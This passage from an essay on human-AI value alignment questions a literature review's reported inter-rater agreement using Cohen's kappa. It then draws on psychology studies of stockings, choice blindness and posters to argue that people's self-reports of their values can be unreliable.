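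The reviewers also disagreed with one another more than their summary suggests. They report agreement of around 85% overall, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70%. On whether a paper defined value, two readers agreed 75% of the time. Some of this would happen by chance. If two readers each answered "no" at random for 80% of papers, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers cover:

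(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 0.22 is low, so the 79% is a rough estimate. Agreement was better on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thin or thick, so the 3% is hard to rely on.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, also found that definitions of value alignment vary widely and are often shallow. The review aimed to select papers that at least attempted a definition, so this result isn't due to including papers on unrelated topics.

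### What people can't report

People may not know why they choose as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons for their choice, but no one mentioned position. Few people care deeply about stockings, and people may know more about their reasons when more is at stake.

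However, people can be wrong about their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a questionnaire that used a magician's trick to reverse two of the statements they had just rated. When explaining their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued well for the opposite of what they had said. This is a reason for caution about the 89% of participants who felt well represented in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial. The woman who accepted a card about loyalty and blessing may have recognized something she had left unsaid, or just accepted a plausible description of herself. She did notice the point about other religions, though, and objected to it more than once.

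Asking for reasons can also push people towards whatever is easiest to explain. Wilson and colleagues (1993) asked some students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster in a set, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who had given reasons more often chose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students. It is probably easier to say why a poster is funny than why a painting is beautiful. An interviewer who keeps asking the man why his brother matters might likewise hear about family duty, because it is easier to put into words than twenty years of shared jokes.

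When asked what they value, some people would leave out things they care about. Rafael, in Kubala's example, thinks following football is a waste of time, so he would give it a low rating in a survey and wouldn't bring it up in an interview about his values. A question about feelings might work better. People are fairly good at predicting how strongly they will feel about an event, so if someone had asked Rafael before the final how he would feel if Germany lost, he might well have said he would be crestfallen.
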